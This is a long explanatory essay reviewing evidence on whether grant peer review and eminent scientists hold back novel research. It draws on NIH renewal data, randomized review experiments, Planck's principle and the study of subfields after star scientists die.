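Two of the three reviewers think the unusual proposal is exceptional and none think that of the conventional one, but the conventional one gets the money. This is partly because the scale stops at 1, so the enthusiasts can't score low enough to offset the critic's 5. Three scores must total 6 or less to average 2.0 or better, and a single 5 brings the total to at least 7. If the institute could afford to fund everything up to 3.0, the unusual proposal would pass easily. Each reviewer therefore comes closer to having a veto as money gets tighter.

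A single score counts for less in a full study section, which has 25 to 50 members. But on many panels, only one or two members evaluate a proposal closely and then make a recommendation to the rest. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that this makes a risky proposal less likely to find an enthusiastic supporter than if every member had assessed it independently.

*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which active biomedical researchers chose between proposals with different patterns of reviewer scores. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that had divided the reviewers, and following their preferences would change about 10% of decisions near the funding line. The experiment doesn't show whether the divisive proposals would have produced better research. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a survey of experiments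 on peer review, notes that researchers have barely explored how best to combine individual evaluations into a decision.

### How often do reviewers disagree?

Reviewers of the same proposal disagree a lot. Boudreau and colleagues describe a 1981 study of applications to the US National Science Foundation, in which scores varied more within proposals than between them. They also describe an analysis of more than 2,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council. Very few had scores that differed significantly from the funding cut-off, so chance largely decided which ones were funded.

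An erratic panel will turn down good conventional proposals as well as good unusual ones, so noise of this kind doesn't necessarily push science towards safe work. It does so if unusual proposals divide reviewers more than conventional ones do and the funder's rule rewards agreement. Nobody can check this directly at the NIH, which destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect their confidentiality.

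### A competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Researchers can get the missing scores by running a competition themselves. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with a leading American medical school that was offering money for research on an endocrine disease. The school received 150 proposals, each by a single author and averaging about six pages. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school as reviewers and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

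To measure novelty, the researchers had a professional librarian tag each proposal with PubMed's standard keywords. They then calculated what share of all possible pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 66 possible pairs, so if 10 of them were new, its novelty would be 15%. Novelty ranged from zero to 47%.

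In the 2012 working paper, Boudreau and colleagues reported that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about 7 places out of 150. The reviewers also scored feasibility, and their doubts about whether novel projects could work explained only a minority of the penalty.

The 2016 article uses a different scale and a smaller sample, so combining its figures with the earlier ones would be misleading. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one if the two were otherwise alike. The most novel fifth of proposals accounts for most of this difference. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised the score, as we would expect if reviewers want some originality but distrust a lot of it.

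The estimate of 2.67 points depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Without controls for the applicant's record, the topic and the proposal's format, the penalty is only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so chance could easily explain it. The researchers argue that they have probably not missed another difference in quality, because further controls barely change the estimate. But an adjustment that makes an effect ten times larger deserves some caution, especially in a sample this small. The 689 scores cover at most 72 proposals, all from within the university. Because novelty varies only between proposals, there is much less independent evidence than 689 scores would suggest.

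The study randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but it did not randomise how novel the proposals were. The researchers acknowledge that more novel proposals may really have had lower expected results.

They also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones. If NIH panels behave the same way, replacing the simple average with a rule that favours strong individual support would do little to help novel proposals, because the problem would be the reviewers' individual scores, not the averaging.

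### Why specialists give lower scores

The experiment is more convincing on the effect of reviewers' expertise, because random assignment let Boudreau and colleagues compare how specialists and non-specialists scored the same proposals. Reviewers who had published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who had not. They also compared each proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about 1 point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, a large gap given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6.

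The researchers think specialists give harsher scores because they notice more faults. Anyone in medicine can see why a cure would be valuable, but it takes a specialist to know that the proposed measurement doesn't work in that tissue. If specialists were marking down competitors out of self-interest, they should have been especially harsh on the proposals closest to their own work, or on those that were both close and novel, and the researchers found neither pattern. The specialists' scores may therefore be more accurate.

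Proximity may work differently at the NIH. In a study that Boudreau and colleagues discuss, Danielle Li found that NIH committees favoured applicants with citation links to their members and seemed to judge these applicants' work more accurately. NIH reviewers know who has applied and discuss the applications together, which could explain the difference. Even if NIH specialists are harsh, ranking applications within each study section should stop a strict panel from reducing funding for its whole field. But a proposal within most members' expertise could still lose to one just outside it that looks better because fewer members can see its faults.

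### When reviewers see each other's scores

Discussion should help a panel if members correct one another's mistakes. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how reviewers respond to other people's opinions in two grant competitions run by an American medical school. The 2017 competition was for computational approaches to health problems, and the 2018 competition offered a total of $250,000 for microbiome research. Altogether, 369 reviewers evaluated 97 proposals, giving 761 reviewer-proposal pairs.

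Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, then saw scores from others and could change her own. The researchers randomly varied whether those scores were higher or lower than hers. Everyone was anonymous, so she could not defer to a famous reviewer. In both competitions, reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs.

This asymmetry would hurt a proposal that divides its reviewers. The unusual proposal in the earlier example scored 1, 1 and 5 on the NIH's scale, where higher is worse. If the two enthusiasts each moved 1 point towards the critic and the critic moved 2 points towards them, the scores would become 2, 2 and 3, and the average would stay at 2.33. If the enthusiasts each moved 2 points and the critic only 1, the scores would become 3, 3 and 4, and the average would worsen by a full point to 3.33.

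Reviewers' comments in the second competition suggest a reason for the asymmetry. After seeing lower scores, reviewers looked again for weaknesses they had missed, while after seeing similar or higher ones, they tended to write about their confidence in their own judgment. Lane and colleagues suspect that reviewers take a low score as a sign of expertise and don't want to look lenient. If specialists are harsher, as they were in the endocrine competition, a reviewer who doesn't know the others has some reason to think that a critic knows more than she does, even though the low scores in this experiment were assigned at random.

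### Bias or a correct judgement of the odds?

A novel proposal can deserve a low score. Suppose a conventional project has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 1, and an unusual project has a 10% chance of success. The conventional project's expected value is 0.6. If the unusual project's success would be worth 5, its expected value is 0.5, and a reviewer is right to score it lower. If success would be worth 10, its expected value is 1.0, and the lower score is a mistake. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from scores alone.

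Katalin Karikó's career shows why examples of rejected work that later succeeded don't settle whether reviewers penalise risky and novel research. Karikó shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for discoveries that made mRNA vaccines possible. Franzoni (2023) recounts in *Funding risky research* that she submitted more than 20 proposals while on the University of Pennsylvania's faculty, received no funding, and lost her faculty position. She made her main discovery, published in 2005, using money from her colleague Drew Weissman. When the NIH turned down her R01 application in 2007, the reviewers wanted preliminary data and thought the experiments were very likely to fail, particularly in living animals.

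The reviewers may have been right about the odds of success, given what they knew. If they made a mistake, it was giving too little weight to what success would be worth. The NIH as a whole was more open to the idea than this story suggests, since a separate programme supported her start-up company in the same year.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers generally pay more attention to what could go wrong with a proposal than to its strengths. In mock reviews reported in *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. A reviewer's own tolerance for risk made no difference, so recruiting bolder reviewers might not change much.

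### Risky grants at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied how reviewers treat risk when scientists apply to renew their grants. They followed 103,164 cycles of R01-equivalent grants (R01s and one closely related type) held by 37,222 scientists from 1980 to 2015. A cycle runs from one competitive review to the next, and 45.2% of the cycles ended in renewal. The researchers measured each grant's risk taking in four ways, using the papers that acknowledged it. The table compares the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants with those of the grants in between.

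| Measure | What makes a grant risky | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | a wide gap in citations between its most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | a paper with a high disruption index | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | pairs of keywords that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
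| Standing out | pairs of keywords that no other grant funded through the same institute and study section that year had used | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The gaps are large for a scientist whose laboratory depends on renewal. On the disruption measure, the riskiest tenth was about a quarter less likely to be renewed than the safest. These estimates compare scientists of similar age, citation record and previous funding, whose grants went through the same study sections. The gaps appeared across the NIH, changed little over time and did not shrink at a grant's second or third renewal. Some narrowed when the researchers also controlled for the number and quality of papers from the grant.

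On every measure, the safest grants beat the average renewal rate by more than the riskiest fell short of it. The difference is greatest for disruption, where the safest grants did much better than average and the most disruptive did only slightly worse. Grants with the very highest disruption scores were even renewed somewhat more often than those scoring just below them. So it is more accurate to say that the NIH rewarded safe work than that it punished the boldest. Either way, scientists have much the same incentive to play safe, but a funder that only created special grants for the boldest projects would leave most of the reward for safe work in place.

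None of the four measures captures risk cleanly. Citations may differ widely because one paper was poor, and reviewers who refuse to renew a grant may be reacting to weak results rather than to the project's ambition. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that a bold project that failed can look just like a bad idea afterwards. The disruption index has the faults discussed earlier, and because the study uses each grant's most disruptive paper, one missing reference list could make a conventional grant look radical. But such random errors would more likely hide a pattern than create one, and the other measures do not use the index.

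The evidence on pivoting has a different problem. A scientist who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant, and the study would record the old one as not renewed. The researchers group scientists who never applied for renewal with those whom panels turned down, although their figures suggest that most did apply. They also checked grants whose original proposals had announced a change of direction and found a penalty of about the same size, so if reviewers are responsible, they were marking scientists down for changes that an earlier panel had agreed to fund.

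The study describes its results as correlations, not as the effect of risk itself. According to a test in the study, an unmeasured influence could explain the results away only if it mattered at least as much as all the measured ones combined. This makes a hidden difference in ability a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

### Why did novelty help at renewal?

Novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. This seems to contradict the result of the endocrine competition, but the two studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the literature. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years, so their measure would also count work on a subject that many laboratories had just taken up. Reviewers could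 easily favour newly popular subjects and still distrust ideas that nobody has tried.

The timing of the review may matter too. Reviewers in the competition had only an idea to judge, but at renewal they could see several years of results. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that scientists choose different projects depending on whether reviewers judge the work before or after it is done. Reviewers judging a proposal count its chance of failing against it, while reviewers judging finished work know whether it failed and can reward a surprising result for its value. Renewal combines both kinds of review, because reviewers judge the last grant's results and the plans for the next one.

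### Who bears the penalty, and is it too large?

Scientists on their first R01-equivalent grant, and those within 10 years of finishing their training, faced a larger penalty on most of the measures. Members of the National Academy of Sciences, the main American honorary society for scientists, seemed to face a smaller one, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The penalty also tended to be larger for more novel research, but in the February 2025 version of the study this difference was clear only for pivoting and standing out, not for extreme outcomes or disruption. Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise write in their revised abstract only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for novel research, while they state the result for new investigators without that qualification.

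Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that these differences are a sign of excessive caution. Reviewers know least about newcomers and new subjects, so a funder that wanted to learn should be more willing to take a chance on them. Their argument has some force, but a fair panel could also produce the pattern for newcomers. If reviewers know little about a scientist, they have good reason to give her latest results more weight, so a disappointing grant will hurt her more than it would hurt someone with 20 years of good work.

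The researchers also found that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones later produced papers that patents cited more often. This was true on all four measures, although the result for extreme outcomes reversed once they controlled for the grant's earlier productivity. They infer that reviewers held risky work to a higher standard, so only the best of it was renewed.

A fair panel could also produce this result. Suppose safe grants are worth 4, 5 or 6 in equal numbers, risky ones are worth 1, 5 or 9 in equal numbers, and reviewers renew anything worth at least 5. The renewed safe grants would be worth 5.5 on average and the renewed risky ones 7, even though both faced the same standard. To show that the standard is higher for risky work, the researchers would have to compare grants that were only just renewed. The patent result still counts against the view that risky research is generally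 worthless and reviewers are right to avoid it.

### Applications that failed or never arrived

Scientists applying for renewals have already convinced one panel, so renewals cannot show how reviewers treat risky first applications, which face much tougher competition. In 2015 the NIH funded 16.1% of applications for new R01-equivalent grants, compared with 34.5% of applications for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt believe their estimates understate the full penalty, because the first panel has probably removed many of the riskiest proposals. Their sample also leaves out grants that produced no papers.

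That is plausible, but it assumes that reviewers of first-time applications also dislike risk. They might be more generous, since the proposed work has not yet had a chance to fail. The renewal study also uses papers from the last project to infer how risky the next one will be. A scientist who did risky work for five years and now wants to do careful follow-up work would still count as a risk taker.

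Many risky proposals never reach reviewers. Bergstrom says in FQxI's *Risky Business* that scientists complain agencies won't fund high-risk research, while agencies say scientists won't propose it. Both can be right if applicants have learned what panels like. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid philanthropic funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research substantially if funders' demands did not constrain them. These scientists might be more cautious with a real grant than their answers suggest, but a study of submitted applications would miss any ideas they had held back.

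The harm done by a wrong rejection depends on what the scientist does next. In research by Daryl Chubin and Edward Hackett, which Boudreau and colleagues cite, between 33% and 48% of scientists whose proposals failed stopped working on that line of research. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate from another study that winning an NIH grant leads to only about one extra publication over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. But an unusual idea may be harder to fund elsewhere, especially if other funders consult the same kind of specialists.

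### Do better scores go to better research?

The best evidence in the panels' favour comes from Li and Agha, who tested whether percentile scores predicted the papers and citations produced by 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Some link is unsurprising because reviewers can see who is already successful, so Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, experience and institution. They also compared grants reviewed by the same study section in the same year.

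After all these controls, a score worse by one standard deviation, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 14.8% fewer citations and 7.3% fewer papers. The study also reports 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The link between scores and both citations and papers was strongest among the best-scored applications, so reviewers were doing more than rejecting hopeless ones.

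In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed these data in the journal *eLife*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH had become so selective that panels mostly had to choose among strong applications. Within this group, they found that scores predicted grants' productivity poorly.

The two findings are compatible, because scores can predict the average result quite well but the result of any particular grant poorly. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A fall of 14.8% from that average is about 43 citations, which is much smaller than the usual differences between grants. Near the funding line, an NIH institute may be choosing between an application at the 12th percentile and one at the 16th, and on Li and Agha's estimate the second would get only about 6% fewer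 citations. The institute does better by following the scores than by ignoring them, but an application it narrowly rejects could easily have done better than one it funds.

Reviewers can also be both good at predicting impact and biased against novelty. Suppose a panel judged every proposal accurately, then marked each novel one down by a point. Its scores would still predict citations, but it would fund too few novel projects. Li and Agha could not detect this bias because they did not compare novel with conventional grants. They also had no results for applications that the NIH turned down. Their main measure may favour conventional work, since novel papers often take longer to attract citations.

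Their result raises a difficulty for funders who want to replace project review with investigator funding. Reviewers' scores predicted later research even among applicants with similar records, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that past achievements could not show. A funder that chose scientists on their records alone would lose that information. HHMI keeps some of it through the research plan and oral defence at renewal.

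## Do leading scientists keep new ideas out of their fields?

Most scientists who score grant applications are established in their fields. The most eminent people in a field also referee papers, train students and show by example which questions are worth asking. If they use this influence to protect their own approach, intentionally or not, the field could be slow to change even if grant panels are fair.

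### Planck's principle

Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that opponents of a new scientific truth rarely change their minds, and that the idea prevails because they eventually die and younger scientists grow up with it. Sociologists of science call this Planck's principle, and it is often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time."

Planck's remark grew out of the reception of his 1879 doctoral thesis on thermodynamics. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a review of a theory in plant physiology, repeats his complaint that the thesis had no effect on physicists. Hermann von Helmholtz had apparently not read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Planck's side did not have to wait for a new generation to win. Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the ideas Planck had built on, and Ludwig Boltzmann, who was 14 years older than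 Planck, did a lot to persuade other physicists.

Charles Darwin made a similar prediction about his own theory. Nintil's *age and science* quotes his hope that "young and rising naturalists" would judge it impartially, along with Thomas Huxley's joke that men of science ought to be strangled at 60. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond checked how quickly British scientists had accepted evolution after 1859. Among those who accepted it within ten years, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so, although the small minority who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average. Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker revisited the question in 1995 and did not find support for the principle either. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes the evidence as the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and reports that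 age made no difference.

The sociologist Peter Messeri found the reverse of Planck's pattern in geology. He studied when 96 North American earth scientists accepted the idea that continents move, which became the theory of plate tectonics. Most of their colleagues still rejected it in the early 1960s, and the few who had accepted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists were quicker to accept it only after 1966, when strong evidence had made it respectable. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* suggests that older scientists risked less by holding unorthodox views because their jobs were more secure. This fits the NIH renewal data, in which early-career scientists were penalized more for risky work on most measures.

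The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. He draws on cases such as Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, which won acceptance within a few years of reaching its finished form, and plate tectonics, which went from speculation to textbook material in about twelve years.

In all of these cases, the new theory was eventually accepted. If a field's leaders had completely suppressed a good idea, it would not appear on anyone's list of scientific revolutions. Revolutionary theories also have unusually strong evidence behind them, which makes them hard to resist for long. Most research is done within a theory that everyone already accepts, where the choice between two reasonable approaches may depend much more on who supports them.

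### Measuring a star's influence after death

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for this kind of influence in everyday biomedical research. Azoulay and Graff Zivin had also worked on the HHMI study. To estimate what a field would have been like without its leading scientist, they studied fields that had suddenly lost one.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Scientists qualified through heavy funding, citations, patents, membership of a national academy, or early honours such as an HHMI appointment. Of the 12,935, 452 scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding NIH grants. They had published an average of 138 papers and received an average of about $16.6 million from the NIH, and half were 61 or younger when they died.

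A star usually works on several topics, and the researchers treated each as a separate subfield. In the life sciences, the head of the laboratory is normally listed as a paper's last author. The researchers took every paper on which the star was the last author in the five years before death, and used PubMed's "related articles" function to find similar papers. This function compares titles, abstracts and standard keywords but ignores citations and shared authorship, which matters because those were among the things the researchers wanted to measure.

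One of the stars was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores. PubMed returned 72 related articles, some by his collaborators and others by people he may never have met, and these articles form one subfield. Herskowitz was the last author on 12 papers between 1998 and 2002, so he contributed 12 subfields to the data. The 452 stars together contributed 3,076 subfields.

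These subfields are much smaller than what most people would call a field. On average, each had 76 articles by the time the star died, not counting the star's own. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no articles. So the study can show whether a leading scientist affects research on spore formation in yeast, but it provides little evidence on whether anyone could hold back all of genetics.

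For comparison, the researchers needed similar subfields whose stars had survived. They matched each dead star's paper with papers from the same journal and year that had a living star as the last author. The matched papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. The Herskowitz paper had ten matches. One was the biophysicist Alan Perelson's paper on how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body. Perelson had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The researchers built a subfield around each match in the same way, which gave them 31,142 control subfields belonging to 5,809 living scientists.

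The comparison can include subjects as different as yeast spores and hepatitis C because it depends only on the two groups of subfields having had similar trends before the death. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the subfields were diverging before then, even though they had not used earlier publication trends to choose the matches. A star scientist who expected to die might still have arranged the succession, for instance by passing the subfield on to favoured collaborators. However, about 41% of the deaths were sudden, which ruled out such planning, and the main results held for those deaths too.

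### Collaborators publish less and others publish more

After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with the control subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The number of NIH grants behind collaborators' work fell by about 23%, and the number behind other people's work rose by about 12%.

The total number of papers rose by 5.2%, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 11%. The total can rise even though collaborators' output fell by a much larger percentage, because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 papers to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97.

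The researchers excluded the stars' own papers from all of these figures so that the loss of a star's output would not show up as a decline in the subfield. That makes sense for studying how other people respond, but it means the 5.2% gain is not the net effect of the death on the subfield's output. If a star had been writing five papers a year for every 100 by other people, the loss of those five papers would cancel almost the whole gain.

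The increase is also relative to the control subfields. In the raw averages, publishing in both groups peaked about two years before the death (or the matching date for a living star) and then declined, but more slowly where the star had died. A peak around that time is unsurprising, since the researchers defined each subfield by its similarity to a paper from those years. Publishing in a typical subfield therefore still fell after the star's death, but other scientists kept working on it for longer than they otherwise would have.

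Both changes grew over time. By the fifth year, the extra papers from non-collaborators fully offset the decline in papers from collaborators.

The estimated fall for collaborators is less stable than the estimated rise for non-collaborators. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016) summarises an earlier draft, in which the fall was about 40%, roughly double the published estimate. The rise was already about 8% in that draft. In the published version, two alternative methods also gave a smaller fall for collaborators, while the results for non-collaborators changed less.

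The study found that when key scientists died, their collaborators suffered, but their subfields as a whole held up or grew slightly compared with similar ones. Other writers have sometimes misreported this. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* cites the study as showing that the deaths led the subfields to collapse.

### Important papers from outsiders

An 8.6% increase would matter little if the extra papers were mediocre. So the researchers ranked every paper by its long-run citations against all biomedical papers from the same year, about 17 million in total, and repeated the comparison for each rank.

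| Citation rank of the papers | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the measurable growth came from papers in the top quarter. The confidence interval for the top percentile is wide, about 17% to 61%, but even the lower end is well above the increase in papers overall.

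Azoulay and colleagues found that the growth in a subfield after its star died came mostly from outsiders. They calculated what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to the star's subfield. The result surprised them because they had expected the growth to come from the star's rivals, who know the subject and no longer have to compete with its leader.

These outsiders were mostly working scientists who had been doing something else. Across all the subfields, only about 1% of the papers came from scientists publishing for the first time. This differs from Planck's account, in which young scientists replace old ones.

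The number of newcomers' papers close to the star's own topic increased by about 10%, while the number further away showed no clear change. But the newcomers drew on different research. The number of their papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least one earlier paper from it did not rise. The new papers also relied more on recent research and on recently introduced combinations of keywords.

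This helps explain why the gain was so large among highly cited papers. An established group will already have tried its own methods on a subfield's main questions. A newcomer with a technique from another area may be able to answer a question the group has been stuck on, and many people will cite the answer because the question matters to them. Selection could also contribute. Moving into an unfamiliar subject takes time and may fail, so scientists are more likely to do it when they have a strong idea.

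The citation results may partly reflect audience size, though. A newcomer's paper can collect citations from both their old subfield and the new one, so it may have more potential readers than a paper by someone who has always worked on yeast spores. The study doesn't separate this effect from other reasons for high citation counts.

Azoulay and colleagues avoid calling the new work disruptive. They scored it with a version of the disruption index and found no sign that it made earlier research in the subfield obsolete. They describe it as a series of small revolutions, in which new ideas become prominent without pushing out the old ones. Because the index is fragile, the score should not carry much weight alone. But it is consistent with the rest of the study, in which the newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions and nothing else suggests that they had overturned its accepted theories.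 Azoulay also said "It's not a revolution" in the American Economic Association's article *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019).

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block newcomers directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had served on a study section, where they could have marked down an outsider's grant application, and only three had edited a journal, where they could have rejected an outsider's paper. Leaving these stars out hardly changed the results, so direct blocking, though the simplest explanation, probably doesn't account for them.

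This rules out formal power as the main explanation, but informal power may still have played a part. Journal editors regularly ask leading scientists for anonymous reports on papers, so a scientist can recommend rejection without being an editor. No public record would show how often the stars did this, how harsh they were, or what they said privately to colleagues on hiring committees.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly stayed away by choice. A scientist considering a move into Herskowitz's subject would have had to compete with him, and might reasonably have chosen another subject. If so, the death of a more eminent star should attract more newcomers. The researchers tested this by splitting the subfields in half in four different ways.

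| Measure of the star's eminence | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, lower half | Rise, upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Citations | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| NIH funding | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Share of the subfield's papers | 6.5% | 13.1% |

The rise was larger in the upper half on all four measures, but the confidence intervals for the two halves overlap each time, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Scientists with a lot of funding usually have a lot of papers, so the four measures describe much the same people and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

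Although the gap is widest in funding, the money that a well-funded star leaves behind probably doesn't explain the growth in newcomers' papers. Each NIH institute funds many subjects, so money that a yeast laboratory no longer needs could easily go to kidney research, and much of it would probably not stay within a subfield of 76 papers. Newcomers also don't seem to have been mainly finishing the star's work. They would probably have cited that work if they were, and most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite it.

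Entry also depended on the people the star left behind. Most of the entry took place in the fields of the more eminent half of the stars, and the next comparisons cover only that half.

| Feature of the subfield | Rise in non-collaborators' papers where the feature was weaker | Rise where it was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Papers address closely related topics | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| Papers cite others in the subfield | 17.5% | 10.1% |
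| Authors work together in tight groups | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Star's collaborators write journal editorials | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Star's collaborators sit on NIH study sections | 14.3% | −7.5% |
| Star's collaborators hold much of the subfield's NIH funding | 19.0% | 8.8% |

The first three rows are about how close-knit a subfield is. If its scientists agree on the questions and methods and mostly write papers with each other, someone with a different approach may expect a poor reception. The other three are about control of money and journals. The researchers had no complete records of journal editors, so they counted editorials instead, after checking that people who wrote several were usually editors.

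All six comparisons point in the same direction. The study-section result is the most striking because it is the only one in which newcomers' papers did not increase, but it is also one of the least certain. Few stars had collaborators on these panels, and the estimate of −7.5% comes from only 1,552 subfields. Chance could have produced a figure that far below zero. The paper also reports that the differences between more and less close-knit subfields are not statistically significant.

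The timing of a star's death is close to random, but which subfields are close-knit or have well-placed collaborators is not. This is the main problem with these comparisons, and more data would not solve it. A subfield might be close-knit because its problems need rare skills, and those skills, rather than the close ties, could keep newcomers out. Azoulay and colleagues therefore describe these results as correlations, not causal effects. Their study gives good evidence that outsiders enter after a star dies, but only suggestive evidence about why they had not entered before.

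### Whether science as a whole gains

The researchers followed the newcomers' careers and found no increase in their total papers or grants. The newcomers' papers in the dead scientist's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere.

This limits what the study can show about breakthroughs. One subfield gained top-percentile papers, but other subfields may have produced fewer as a result. The newcomers presumably moved because they thought the new subject was a better opportunity, so their work may still have been more valuable after the move. However, the study cannot measure the value of the projects they gave up.

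The effect of a star's death is also different from the effect of a star's career. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's research had been losing momentum before the death. These stars had probably contributed a great deal earlier, and no one can know what a star who died at 61 would have done in the next ten years. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long", but they left this sentence out of the published abstract.

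They may have been right to drop it, because the findings on stars' ages do not fit the idea very well. Most of the effect came from subfields whose stars had died relatively young, while the effect among older stars was small and imprecisely estimated. If scientists became greater obstacles as they aged, the effect should have been largest after the oldest stars died. Perhaps outsiders had already begun to enter the older stars' subfields, or perhaps a 72-year-old close to retirement deterred them less than the prospect of competing with a 50-year-old for 20 more years. Either way, a compulsory retirement age would do little about the younger stars, who seem to have had the most effect.

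Gatekeeping may have benefits too. A new subfield can make faster progress if its members share methods and assumptions, and someone has to enforce them. The chance to shape a subject may also be one of the rewards that lead young scientists to take risks. AEA quotes Azoulay's prediction that "the blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow." For these reasons, the researchers draw no definite policy conclusions.

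They also warn against applying the result to other sciences. Biomedical researchers work in many small, fairly independent groups, and a scientist with ordinary laboratory equipment can often move between subjects. In particle physics, nobody can enter without access to an accelerator, so the people who control it would probably choose a leading scientist's successor from among themselves. In pure mathematics, where people often work alone or in pairs, a leading figure may be much less able to keep others out. The study's closest test was the 10% of subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials, which need large organisations and a lot of money. The estimates for these subfields were similar to the rest, but too imprecise to show whether the effect differed there.

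The results therefore partly fit both the gatekeeping and the talent explanations, and the combined effect does not distinguish between them. The net increase is small and uncertain, leaves out the star's own papers, and probably came at the expense of other subfields, so it is not enough to show that science would be better off with fewer stars.

### Do scientists resist new ideas as they age?

If established scientists do slow their fields, one reason might be that people become less interested in new ideas as they age. Researchers have mostly studied this by looking at what scientists write about and whom they cite.

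The economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for terms that had recently come into use, and checked how long the authors had been publishing. They found that scientists earlier in their careers were more likely to try out newer ideas in their papers, according to *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*. This is the clearest support for Planck among these studies, although using a new idea early is different from coming up with one. By this measure, a young scientist who takes up a fashionable technique counts as open to new ideas, while the older scientist who invented it counts only if they keep using the latest terms.

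Evidence from the papers scientists cite is less consistent. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that from about age 41 until the end of their careers, professors cited increasingly old literature on average. The study treats this as a sign that older professors are further from the research front. But *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012), which covered 21,562 authors in leading journals, found that senior researchers cited more of the old foundational papers but otherwise used references much as their junior colleagues did, so they did not appear out of touch. Highly productive and collaborative scientists of any age tended to be the ones working at the research front.

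The two results can both be true. The second study could include senior scientists only if they still published in leading journals, and those who had fallen behind may have moved to lesser journals or stopped publishing. The scientists in the second study are more relevant to whether leading scientists hold back their fields, because a professor who no longer follows the literature may do little new work but probably has little power over other people's work.

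*The Impact of Heterogeneous Shared Leadership in Scientific Teams* (2023) summarises research by Cui and colleagues, who separated citations that build on a paper from those that dispute it. They found that older scientists preferred older references and were also more likely to challenge new work. Citing old papers does not harm other people's new ideas, but challenging new work might. Whether this slows a field depends on how often the critics are right. Most new claims in science turn out to be wrong or unimportant, and an experienced critic can save other people a lot of time. A study that only counts disputes cannot separate useful criticism from obstruction.

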